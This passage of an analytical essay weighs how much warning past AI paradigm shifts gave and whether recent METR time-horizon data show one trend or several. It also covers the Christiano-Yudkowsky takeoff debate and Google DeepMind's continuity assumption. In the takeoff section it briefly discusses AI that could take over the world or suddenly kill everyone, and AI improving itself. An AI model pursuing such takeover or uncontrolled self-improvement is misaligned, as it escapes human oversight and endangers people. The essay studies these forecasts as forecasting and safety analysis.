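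Small tests in 2017 could easily have misled an observer. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, December 2017) found that the error of language models fell as a power of the amount of training data, with almost the same exponent for LSTMs and another recurrent design. Better designs lowered the error without making it fall more steeply as data grew. Hestness and colleagues inferred that researchers should be able to compare designs on small datasets. But both of their language-model designs were recurrent, and the transformer, then six months old, seems not to have followed this pattern. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can even be the more efficient design at very small scales. In that case, the two curves cross at a certain amount of compute, and the date of the crossover depends on when researchers can afford that much.

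An observer who took the transformer seriously when it first appeared had 15 months' warning before it took the lead on WikiText-103. Other researchers switched quickly, and by 2019 most leading language models were transformers. Astral Codex Ten counts five years from the transformer to ChatGPT, which it calls the first commercially successful transformer product, and attributes most of that time to scaling up. But Google was using a transformer in its search engine by October 2019, so wide use took closer to two years.

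### Chess engines

A chess engine searches through possible moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. For decades, programmers wrote the evaluation by hand, with points for each piece and adjustments for factors such as king safety. In September 2015 Matthew Lai, a student in London, published Giraffe, an engine whose neural network had learned to evaluate positions. It played at the level of an International Master, which is strong for a person but far below the best engines.

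Stronger evidence came from Go, for which nobody had managed to write a good evaluation by hand. DeepMind's neural program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In October 2017 its successor learned the game only by playing itself. Two months later, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess, had won 28 and drawn 72 of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading engine with a hand-written evaluation.

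The warning was therefore between two and 27 months. Critics objected that AlphaZero ran on special hardware and that Stockfish had played with unfavourable settings. The first result under neutral conditions came in May 2019, when Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project modelled on AlphaZero, beat Stockfish in the final of a major engine championship.

Stockfish then adopted its rival's main advantage. A version released in September 2020 kept the old search but evaluated most positions with a small neural network, a technique borrowed from programs that play shogi (Japanese chess). It gained roughly 100 points on the Elo scale, on which a 100-point lead means scoring about 64 per cent against the weaker side. The previous version had gained about 50 points in 14 months, so the gain equalled a little over two years of progress at that rate. Stockfish's developers removed the last of the hand-written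 evaluation in 2023, by which time users of the strongest engine had seen its method of evaluation change completely without having to switch programs. The longer record is also smooth, though Grace notes one result, in 2008, that was four years ahead of the trend.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which biologists want to predict from the order of the amino acids. The leading programs used to search for the shape with the lowest energy, using simplified physics and fragments of known structures. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested such programs every two years on proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100, and biologists regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

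For the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to use as a template, the best team's median score stayed mostly in the thirties for about a decade and reached roughly 40 in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to almost 60 in 2018, and a redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, reached 87 in 2020. This is the clearest jump among the six cases. At the average pace of the decade before, the 2018 gain would have taken more than ten years. But scores had already risen faster in the 2016 contest, and at that pace the same gain would have taken only a few years.

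Specialists in protein structure prediction had two to four years of warning before deep learning displaced earlier methods, depending on how the change is dated. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, so comparing related sequences reveals which parts are close to each other. In 2016 Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago showed that a deep network could extract far more of this information than earlier methods. The first AlphaFold, in 2018, predicted the distances between amino acids rather than just which ones touch, but it still folded the chain by minimising an energy-like score. Because it combined old and new methods, the change could be dated either to 2018 or to 2020, when AlphaFold 2 predicted the structure directly.

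DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 and a large database of its predictions in July 2021. By the 2022 CASP contest in protein structure prediction, most of the best teams were building on it.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is an LLM trained further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way write long chains of intermediate steps and often go back to correct mistakes.

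In January 2022, researchers at Google showed that LLMs solve more problems when prompted with examples of step-by-step working. That March, a group at Stanford and Google published STaR, a method in which a model generates its own working and is trained on the attempts that reach the right answer. The whole idea was in print two and a half years before the first major product to use it.

In November 2023 Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough, because it could solve school-level mathematics problems. GPT-4 could already solve most such problems, so outsiders had trouble telling whether this mattered. In July 2024 Reuters described an OpenAI project on advanced reasoning called Strawberry. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, ten months after the first report and two months after the second.

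On the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had solved about 12 per cent of the problems. The preview solved about 45 per cent, and the full o1 model 74 per cent. But when people compared answers to requests for help with personal writing, they did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o. The record therefore shows a jump in mathematics and hardly any change in writing. An overall estimate, which Gundlach and colleagues cite from Ho and Berg (2025), equates the switch to reasoning with a tenfold increase in training compute, at the price of much higher running costs. Developers were increasing the compute of notable models about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase was worth roughly 20 months. (How far reasoning has changed the pace of progress since then is a separate question.)

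Other developers caught up within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, with a description of the method, and Google, Anthropic and xAI all had reasoning models by the end of March. Ordinary users were slower to adopt reasoning models. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that under 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users had been using them on a given day, and that this rose to 7 per cent after the release of GPT-5, which chooses when to reason.

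There is a fair case for calling reasoning models a new paradigm. They improve in their own way, through more reinforcement learning and more time spent on each answer, and they have their own limits, since the training works best where a computer can check the result. Astral Codex Ten lists the method alongside the transformer as a landmark. But DeepSeek's experiments are evidence against calling it a new paradigm. DeepSeek raised an existing LLM's AIME score from 16 to 71 per cent with reinforcement learning alone, while the network and most of its knowledge stayed the same.

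Reasoning training is better described as an addition to existing methods, as in the multiplicative model of Ge and colleagues. OpenAI spent the months before o1-preview making this addition work, and no rival method was visibly catching up during that time.

### The warning times together

The table gives the four dates for each case. The date in the "Serious rival" column is in each case open to argument.

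| Change | First working version | Serious rival | Ahead in performance | Dominant in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks in image recognition | 1989 | Early 2011 to February 2012 | October 2012 | 2013, contest entries |
| Neural translation | 2013 | 2013 to September 2014 | October 2014, BLEU | 2016–17 |
| Transformers | June 2017 | June 2017 | June 2017, translation; September 2018, language modelling | 2019, leading language models |
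| Neural evaluation in chess | 1990s | September 2015 to October 2017 | December 2017 | September 2020 |
| AlphaFold | 2018 | 2016 to 2018 | 2018 or 2020 | 2021–22 |
| Reasoning models | 2022 | March 2022 to July 2024 | September 2024 | Early 2025, among developers |

Taking the latest and the earliest defensible first sign gives a range of warning times for each case.

| Change | Shortest warning | Longest warning | Record curve |
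|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks in image recognition | 8 months | 20 months | Small jump, then a steeper slope |
| Neural translation | Under 2 months | 1 year | No jump in BLEU |
| Transformers | None | 15 months | Jump of about 2 years, slope change uncertain |
| Neural evaluation in chess | 2 months | 27 months | Jump of under 2 years |
| AlphaFold | 2 years | 4 years | Large jump |
| Reasoning models | 2 months | 30 months | Jump in mathematics, little change in writing |

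The median warning time is two months by the strict reading and about two years by the generous one. Both are shorter than the three to five years of warning that engineers had before the jet took the official speed record. The uncertainty about when a careful person should have noticed each change is larger than most of the differences between the cases.

Six cases are also very few. A seventh drawn from the same source would have a two in seven chance of falling outside the range of the first six, because each of the seven is equally likely to be the longest or the shortest. The six are also not independent. The first four, in which a learned method displaced a hand-built one (images, translation, chess and proteins), all depended on the same fall in the cost of computation. Two of those four came from the same laboratory, and the transformer grew out of neural translation. The cases may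 be closer to one large change observed in several fields. Only the transformer and reasoning models arose when neural networks were already the dominant method, and the generous readings for those two are 15 and 30 months.

Hindsight lengthens these estimates of warning time. Each first sign is in the table because the method later succeeded, but a reader in 2011 or 2017 would have found it among many others. Just before AlexNet, for example, many researchers thought that deep networks needed preliminary training on unlabelled data, which Cireşan and colleagues showed was unnecessary. Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, published work on capsule networks in the autumn of 2017, a few months after the transformer appeared. This new design for image recognition attracted wide attention but never displaced the existing one. Someone who had prepared for every method with early results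 as good as Giraffe's or STaR's would have prepared for many that failed, though nobody has counted how many.

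## Whether recent AI data show one trend or several curves

ImageNet and CASP each tested a single skill, but LLMs do many kinds of work. The record curve that people cite most often for LLMs is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has plotted it since March 2025. Progress looks like one steady exponential on METR's plot, but other researchers have fitted an S-curve to the same points or split them into two curves.

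### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed experts on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave AI models the same tasks. A task's length is the average time that successful experts took. METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks, and for 29 per cent of those it had no usable human times and relied on an expert's value instead. For each model, METR fits a curve for the probability *p* of solving a task of length *t*:

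$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

The horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. This curve is logistic in task length, not time, so its shape is not evidence of whether progress is slowing down.

The trend comes from a second fit. METR draws a straight line through the logarithms of the leading models' horizons, plotted against release date, *d*:

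$$\ln h = c_0 + c_1 d$$

This is exponential growth with a doubling time of $\ln 2 / c_1$. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold each year. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the first fit does not use release dates, so the method does not force the points onto a line.

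Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) puts the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

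### A fit that put the peak in June 2025

Ge and colleagues dispute the exponential. From METR's 28 models they took the 15 that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve to their horizons:

$$h(d) = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)}}$$

Here *γ* is the ceiling. The best fit put the curve's midpoint, or inflection point, on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had also fitted an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

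Their second model multiplies a base curve by a reasoning curve:

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2 \, r(d)\bigr)$$

The base factor, *b*, and the reasoning factor, *r*, each follow an S-curve, and *r* is zero for a model without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for *b*, two months after o1-preview came out, and 6 June 2026 for *r*. On this account, base models began to level off just as reasoning became the main source of progress, and the combined growth looks like a single exponential.

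Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error. The last column gives the square root of that error, assuming from the size of the horizons that they are in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, two S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, two flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
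| Base and reasoning, two exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve has by far the lowest error, but the comparison favours it. Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising that same error, whereas METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon and the two-factor models aim to predict success on individual tasks. The error is also in squared minutes, so it depends almost entirely on the last few models. A 10 per cent miss on GPT-5 is 14 minutes, while GPT-2's horizon was so short that any curve near zero comes close to it. All the errors are measured on the same 15 points used for fitting. Ge and colleagues concede most of this and describe their model as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a refutation of it. The version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*,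 though its abstract still disclaims any rigorous forecast.

### What later models did to the forecast

In mid-2025 the best horizon was about two hours (Kwa and colleagues give 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3). The single S-curve was then halfway up, so it implied a ceiling of roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its plot in December 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes (AXRP's *47*, 2026, an interview with a METR researcher), though its error bars included four hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the next Claude model, Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which excludes four hours. In January Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, and by March she considered that much too low.

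The two-factor model forecast a later and higher plateau. It tracked METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. A seven-month doubling time, starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, gives a time horizon of about seven hours by then. The reasoning factor could at most double after its inflection point, and the base factor was already a year and a half past its own, so the model's ceiling was probably around 15 hours.

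In November 2026 METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The exact figure is uncertain because METR's older tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours and the human times for many of the longest tasks are estimates. Even so, a working week is more than twice the two-factor ceiling and about ten times the single S-curve's ceiling.

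Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had already made fun of the forecast in May 2026. He gave it first place in a list of trends that forecasters had wrongly expected to flatten, ahead of official predictions for solar power and birth rates, because the first model released after the analysis missed the curve. His alternative for people who don't understand what drives a trend is Lindy's Law, by which a trend will typically last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In the version he uses, the chance that a trend of age *T* ends within the next *x* years is

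$$P = \frac{x}{T + x}$$

Alexander dates the trend from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote, and Lindy's Law gives a 2/9 (22 per cent) chance of its ending within two years. If a new trend began in 2024, it was about two years old, and the chance rises to 50 per cent. Lindy's Law therefore cannot settle whether there is one trend or several, because it requires a starting date, and choosing one depends on the answer to that question.

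### Components that survive the failed forecast

A wrong date for the plateau is weak evidence against the idea that progress has several components. To date the plateau, Ge and colleagues had to assume that reasoning had a ceiling they could estimate from about a year of data, and that no further improvement would arrive in time to prevent it. Early data rarely give a reliable estimate of a ceiling, as the Covid-19 forecasts showed. They also wrote that exponential growth would end only if breakthroughs stopped. The growth since July 2026 could mean that reasoning has a higher ceiling than they estimated or that a further improvement has joined it, and the horizons would look the same in both cases.

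The best evidence for more than one curve is a change of slope around 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's data, estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before then and have grown tenfold a year since. It links the change to reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because developers could increase reinforcement learning compute far faster than total training compute only while it was a small share of the total. There was no sign of the slowdown by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year.

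Measuring progress in human task time could distort a change of slope. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so METR's plot exaggerates some of the progress that followed it. But o3 was well past the 30-minute mark by April 2025, so this effect cannot explain the rapid growth since then.

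Progress also seems to vary by type of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A component that depends on reinforcement learning should raise coding scores faster than judgement, because code is easier to check. But METR's earlier work on other domains fits a single broad trend better than several curves, because it found similar exponential trends at very different levels. For example, horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

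Figures from inside AI companies show an even wider gap between kinds of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80 per cent success. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its researchers' everyday tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly since June than the benchmark trend. Naam acknowledges that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some everyday tasks may be impossible for anyone. If the difference in growth is real, a forecaster who relies on METR's trend will expect AI to change office work, including AI research, sooner than it does.

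Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives AI companies' revenue as a real example of a total whose growth speeds up because its faster-growing part gains share. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share rose, the leading companies' combined revenue growth (excluding Google's Gemini) rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.

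### Waves in the number of AI systems

*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* looks for separate curves in a much longer record, the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. Its formula adds up logistic curves:

$$L(t) = a_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{a_i}{1 + e^{-(t - m_i)/w_i}}$$

Each wave has a ceiling $a_i$, a midpoint $m_i$ and a pace $w_i$. Three waves gave the best fit. The last column follows from the fitted paces.

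| Wave | Midpoint | Ceiling | Time from 10 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 systems | 10 years |
| Second | 1993 | 63 systems | 32 years |
| Third, deep learning | 2024 | 1,665 systems | 19 years |

The three waves account for 99.96 per cent of the variation in the data, against 98.5 per cent for a single logistic curve and 94.5 per cent for an exponential. These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because a cumulative total never falls and almost any rising curve will follow it closely. A formula with built-in oscillations did nearly as well as the three waves, at 99.95 per cent. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* concludes from its fit that the present wave will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough.

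The number of systems is a poor measure of capability, because a model that solves a famous open problem and a slightly better image classifier each add one to the total. The count could level off because only a few companies can afford to train leading models, even if each new model is far better than the last. It could also rise quickly because many laboratories are copying the same method. The study's second dataset, the number of AI papers, has the same weakness, since it measures how many people are writing about AI.

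The study's estimates of the ceiling are also inconsistent. Separate fits for academia, industry and collaborations between the two put the third wave's midpoint in 2017, 2022 and 2021, all earlier than the 2024 midpoint for the total. Their ceilings add up to about 1,190 systems, compared with 1,665 in the fit for the total. Unless hundreds of systems belong to none of the three groups, at least one of these fits must be far off. The waves describe past surges of activity in AI, but they don't reliably date the end of the current one.

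### What Anthropic and Google found in their own data

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes a broader measure than the time horizon. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by estimating how able each model is and how hard each test is, much as examiners put students who took different exams on one scale. Nguyen and Fithian explain that the index can cover more kinds of ability because it isn't tied to human working time, but that its points have no plain meaning. A change in its slope can still be informative, since the comparison is with the index's own past.

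Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own version of the index, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The new pace is about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which also drew on internal records and interviews, concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's help with research probably explained most of the difference. Outsiders cannot check that explanation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR said that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations.

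Part of the apparent acceleration may be a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results for public models alone could be explained by a single step up at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest model, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's graph without Anthropic's mid-sized models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches the points well. If that fit is right, nearly a third of the apparent acceleration was a one-time gain.

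The difference between a jump and a change in slope matters because the two have different causes. A larger model trained with more compute would produce a jump, and progress would then return to its old pace unless compute kept growing faster than before. AI-assisted research would steepen the slope, which could keep rising as the assistants improved. A new training method could produce either pattern. If Anthropic had such a method and kept it secret, outsiders could mistake its effects for those of AI assistance.

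In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind said that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's part in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

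Both companies could be right about their own progress. The indices cover different tests and have no common unit, and Anthropic's researchers may benefit more from their models than Google's do. But AI writes much of the code at both companies, so a large share of AI-written code isn't enough to double the pace of progress. Neither company attributes its recent gains to a new basic method. The move to reasoning models is still the clearest case of a new method changing the slope.

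### Why many curves fit the same record

METR's data are compatible with very different futures. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes of growth to the results on METR's revised tasks and finds that they describe the past about equally well. These are the average dates at which each would reach two longer horizons:

| Shape of growth | One month | 125 years |
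|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Faster than exponential, power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Faster than exponential, quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve in ability | Almost never | Almost never |

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, replied that results going back to 2019 would favour the exponential or something slightly faster. Refitting with the older models barely distinguished the four shapes, but it showed a kink that no single smooth curve fit well. The newest results point towards the faster curves. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is about two doublings short of a working month. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027, earlier than all three average dates. This check is rough because METR has changed its tasks.

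The shape of a trend also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal-sized units like degrees of temperature, each of which represents the same amount of extra heat. Growth that is exponential in hours is a straight line in the logarithm of hours, and nobody can show which is closer to capability itself. Claims about acceleration, inflection points and plateaus depend on which scale is used, but a crossover between two methods does not, because stretching or squeezing a scale never changes which method scores higher.

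Fitting curves to these records gave a doubling time that holds up under reanalysis, and later results ruled out a ceiling of four hours and probably one of 15 hours. Curve fitting cannot show how many components lie behind the growth or when the next will arrive. It also cannot reveal a rival to LLMs that still performs worse, because every model in METR's trend is an LLM.

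## The argument that heavy investment makes overtaking gradual

The record curve doesn't show a rival that still performs worse than LLMs, so forecasts of how one would overtake them have to rest on how people do research and spend money. One argument for a gradual crossover has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many people with a lot of money are trying to improve AI.
2. They divide the work into many parts, so one advance rarely moves the whole.
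3. A new method is poor at first, and people adopt it once it is slightly better than the old one.
4. Therefore observers can see a challenger coming, and the jump at the crossover is small.

### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument to Robin Hanson, who was defending a version of it by 2008. Its best-known defender since then has been Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

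In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) predicted that, during the transition to AI that far exceeds human abilities, world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, although a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which is faster than the world economy has ever grown and compares with 3 or 4 per cent in recent decades.

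His main reason is that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build than the powerful AI itself, so somebody will build it first. Investors seeking profit make this more likely. If a group could raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world, another group could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

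An obvious counterexample is human evolution. Human brains are structured much like chimpanzee brains, but only humans build nuclear power stations. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for that kind of usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful. He thinks technologies often change abruptly in features nobody is trying to improve, and much more gradually in features people are working on.

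Christiano's essay is about AI as a whole, but he later applied the same reasoning to rival methods. He accepted that a competitor with a faster rate of progress could produce a very large gain. The size would depend on whether people adopted the new method when it was already far ahead or while it was still slightly worse than the old one, and he thought the second more likely. He expected the growth rate to change fairly quickly at the crossover, because the total is the sum of a slow-growing part and a fast-growing one.

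### Yudkowsky's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute MIRI, expects ordinary economic growth to continue until an AI suddenly kills everyone. In September 2021 he wrote a long reply to Christiano's essay and then debated it with him online.

His best objection is that heavy investment in AI may not go to the method that wins. He accepted that crowded industries such as chipmaking improve steadily through many small innovations, but pointed out that inventors often work on things few others are pursuing. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with what the world was spending on transport. In the 2010s companies invested billions in better software, but AlphaGo was built by about 15 people with a large company's chips, and no other team with similar resources was building anything like it.

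Christiano answered that AlphaGo came from a large laboratory entering a field previously left to individual programmers, and that even so the jump was only a few years of progress. He agreed that neglected things are easier to improve. But he expected spending on AI research, which he put at around $10 billion a year in 2021, to reach trillions before AI could transform the world, and every relevant technology to get a large share. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world went from having spent $100 billion in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

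Yudkowsky also denied that dividing the work into many parts makes the result smooth. A system built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not perform 95 per cent as well as one with all 20. His example was a nuclear chain reaction. If each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average, the reaction dies out, and if each causes 1.001, it grows exponentially. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 and the second has grown by about the same factor. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold.

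Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. He therefore expected AI to overtake human researchers when it could improve AI about as fast as they could. He thought it would be odd if AI stayed behind them until it could double its own abilities in ten seconds. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but thought the mediocre stage might last only a month, or even an hour.

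He also doubted that people adopt a new method as soon as it is slightly better. Regulators and large organisations reject small improvements, he argued, so only very large ones get through. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, for example, but need far longer to get permission to sell it. A company whose AI was about to end the world might have been able to use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would have approved the car a few years too late. Past market substitutions support him on this point. But people who test prototypes can still notice a new method before it is widely adopted.

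Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding something to bet on, because Yudkowsky predicted little about the years before a catastrophe. They discussed Codex, then OpenAI's new model for writing computer code. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would greatly surprise him. The leading AI companies' combined revenue has since grown much faster than Christiano's guess for Codex, but it did not appear all at once. That fits Christiano's general picture, but it is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who could accept steady revenue growth right up to a sudden catastrophe.

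### Google DeepMind's case against a rival paradigm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that performs at least as well as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan assumes that the current paradigm will remain the main way of improving AI for the foreseeable future.

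Part of Shah and colleagues' case is that current methods are unlikely to stall soon. Developers have been increasing the compute of the largest training runs about fourfold a year, twice as fast as mobile phone use grew at its peak. An analysis they cite found that electricity, chips, data and the minimum time each training step takes were each unlikely to prevent a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030.

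Shah and colleagues also doubt that a rival paradigm could attract enough money and people. Companies have bought chips and built data centres for the current paradigm, and a new one would probably use them less efficiently. Engineers have also trained in the skills the current paradigm needs. As long as it keeps delivering progress, investing in an alternative is riskier, takes longer to produce a return and may make existing equipment worthless. Shah and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the rising cost of training gives developers more reason to look for a cheaper method.

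Finally, they know of no alternative, new or mature, that comes close to competing. They admit this is not decisive, since there have been many paradigm shifts in the past and they cannot know everything AI researchers are doing. Watching for a close competitor would also give late warning, because a fast-improving challenger can be far behind for years before it overtakes.

Their definition of the current paradigm makes the assumption easier to satisfy than it sounds. It covers any approach that uses growing amounts of computation and data for learning and search, with better algorithms to make both more efficient. Their examples of a different paradigm are systems that hardly learn and computer emulations of human brains. A learning system that replaced LLMs, such as the one Yann LeCun expects, could count as part of the current paradigm. It might also use the same chips and engineers,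 in which case past investment would help it catch up, as it helped the transformer.

Someone who argues that a new paradigm is unlikely because hardly anyone invests in alternatives cannot also assume that heavy investment will make its arrival gradual. If investment is that weak, an alternative that does succeed will come from a neglected field, where nobody has yet found the easy improvements.

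Shah and colleagues explain what would follow if they were wrong. If current methods stalled, their plan would matter less because the danger would grow more slowly. If a new paradigm took over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate, and Google DeepMind would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach.

### Why many streams of work should make progress smooth

The plan also relies on approximate continuity, the assumption that general AI abilities will not make large jumps when compute, data and research effort rise gradually. Shah and colleagues argue that when thousands of researchers spend billions of dollars on a problem, they split it into many streams of work, so a jump in one stream has a limited effect on overall progress.

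Some are complements, meaning that each one needs the others. Suppose a job has ten steps that take equally long. Making one step instantaneous speeds up the job by only 11 per cent, because the other nine become the bottleneck. Others are substitutes, whose contributions add up, and good luck in one tends to offset bad luck in another. If *n* equal streams each make an average yearly gain of *μ* with a standard deviation of *σ*, and the correlation between any two is *ρ*, then the relative variability of total progress, *V*, is

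$$V = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With 100 independent streams, total progress is a tenth as variable as progress in one stream. With a correlation of 0.25 between streams, it is about half as variable, and adding more streams would never bring it below half. Shah and colleagues assume only that the streams are partly independent. A new basic method could weaken even this partial independence, because it can improve many streams at once, as neural networks did.

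Results from language models support the view that progress is continuous within one paradigm. One study that Shah and colleagues cite predicted a model's average score on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the model's training compute. Single tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct in one step, and the two they describe involved roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. They also found the specific arguments for future jumps weak. AI Impacts found the same in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It sees no convincing reason to expect more jumps in AI than in other technologies, but considers the question open.

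Asking a model to reason step by step is a small example of one method overtaking another without a sudden jump in performance. The technique beats direct answering only in models above a certain size. But its average performance improves smoothly as models grow, so someone who plotted both methods' performance against model size could have predicted the crossover.

All these results come from making models of one general kind larger or prompting them differently, so they cannot show what happens when a different kind of system takes over. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently large paradigm shift could create a new set of problems to work on and a very different rate of progress, which would challenge the continuity assumption. Even within their broad paradigm, they do not rule out a new training technique that starts well above existing methods, though they consider it unlikely.

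### Smooth in effort, sudden in time

Continuity in this sense doesn't limit how fast AI improves from one month to the next. Suppose that once a challenger first looks like a serious rival, it needs another 100 units of research effort to overtake the incumbent. If the field supplies 25 units a year, people have four years of warning. If AI systems raise the supply to 1,200 units a year, the warning shrinks to one month. Progress is equally smooth relative to effort in both cases.

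Shah and colleagues take this possibility seriously and use an economic model to describe it. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *c* a fixed stock of compute. If AI systems do all the research, then

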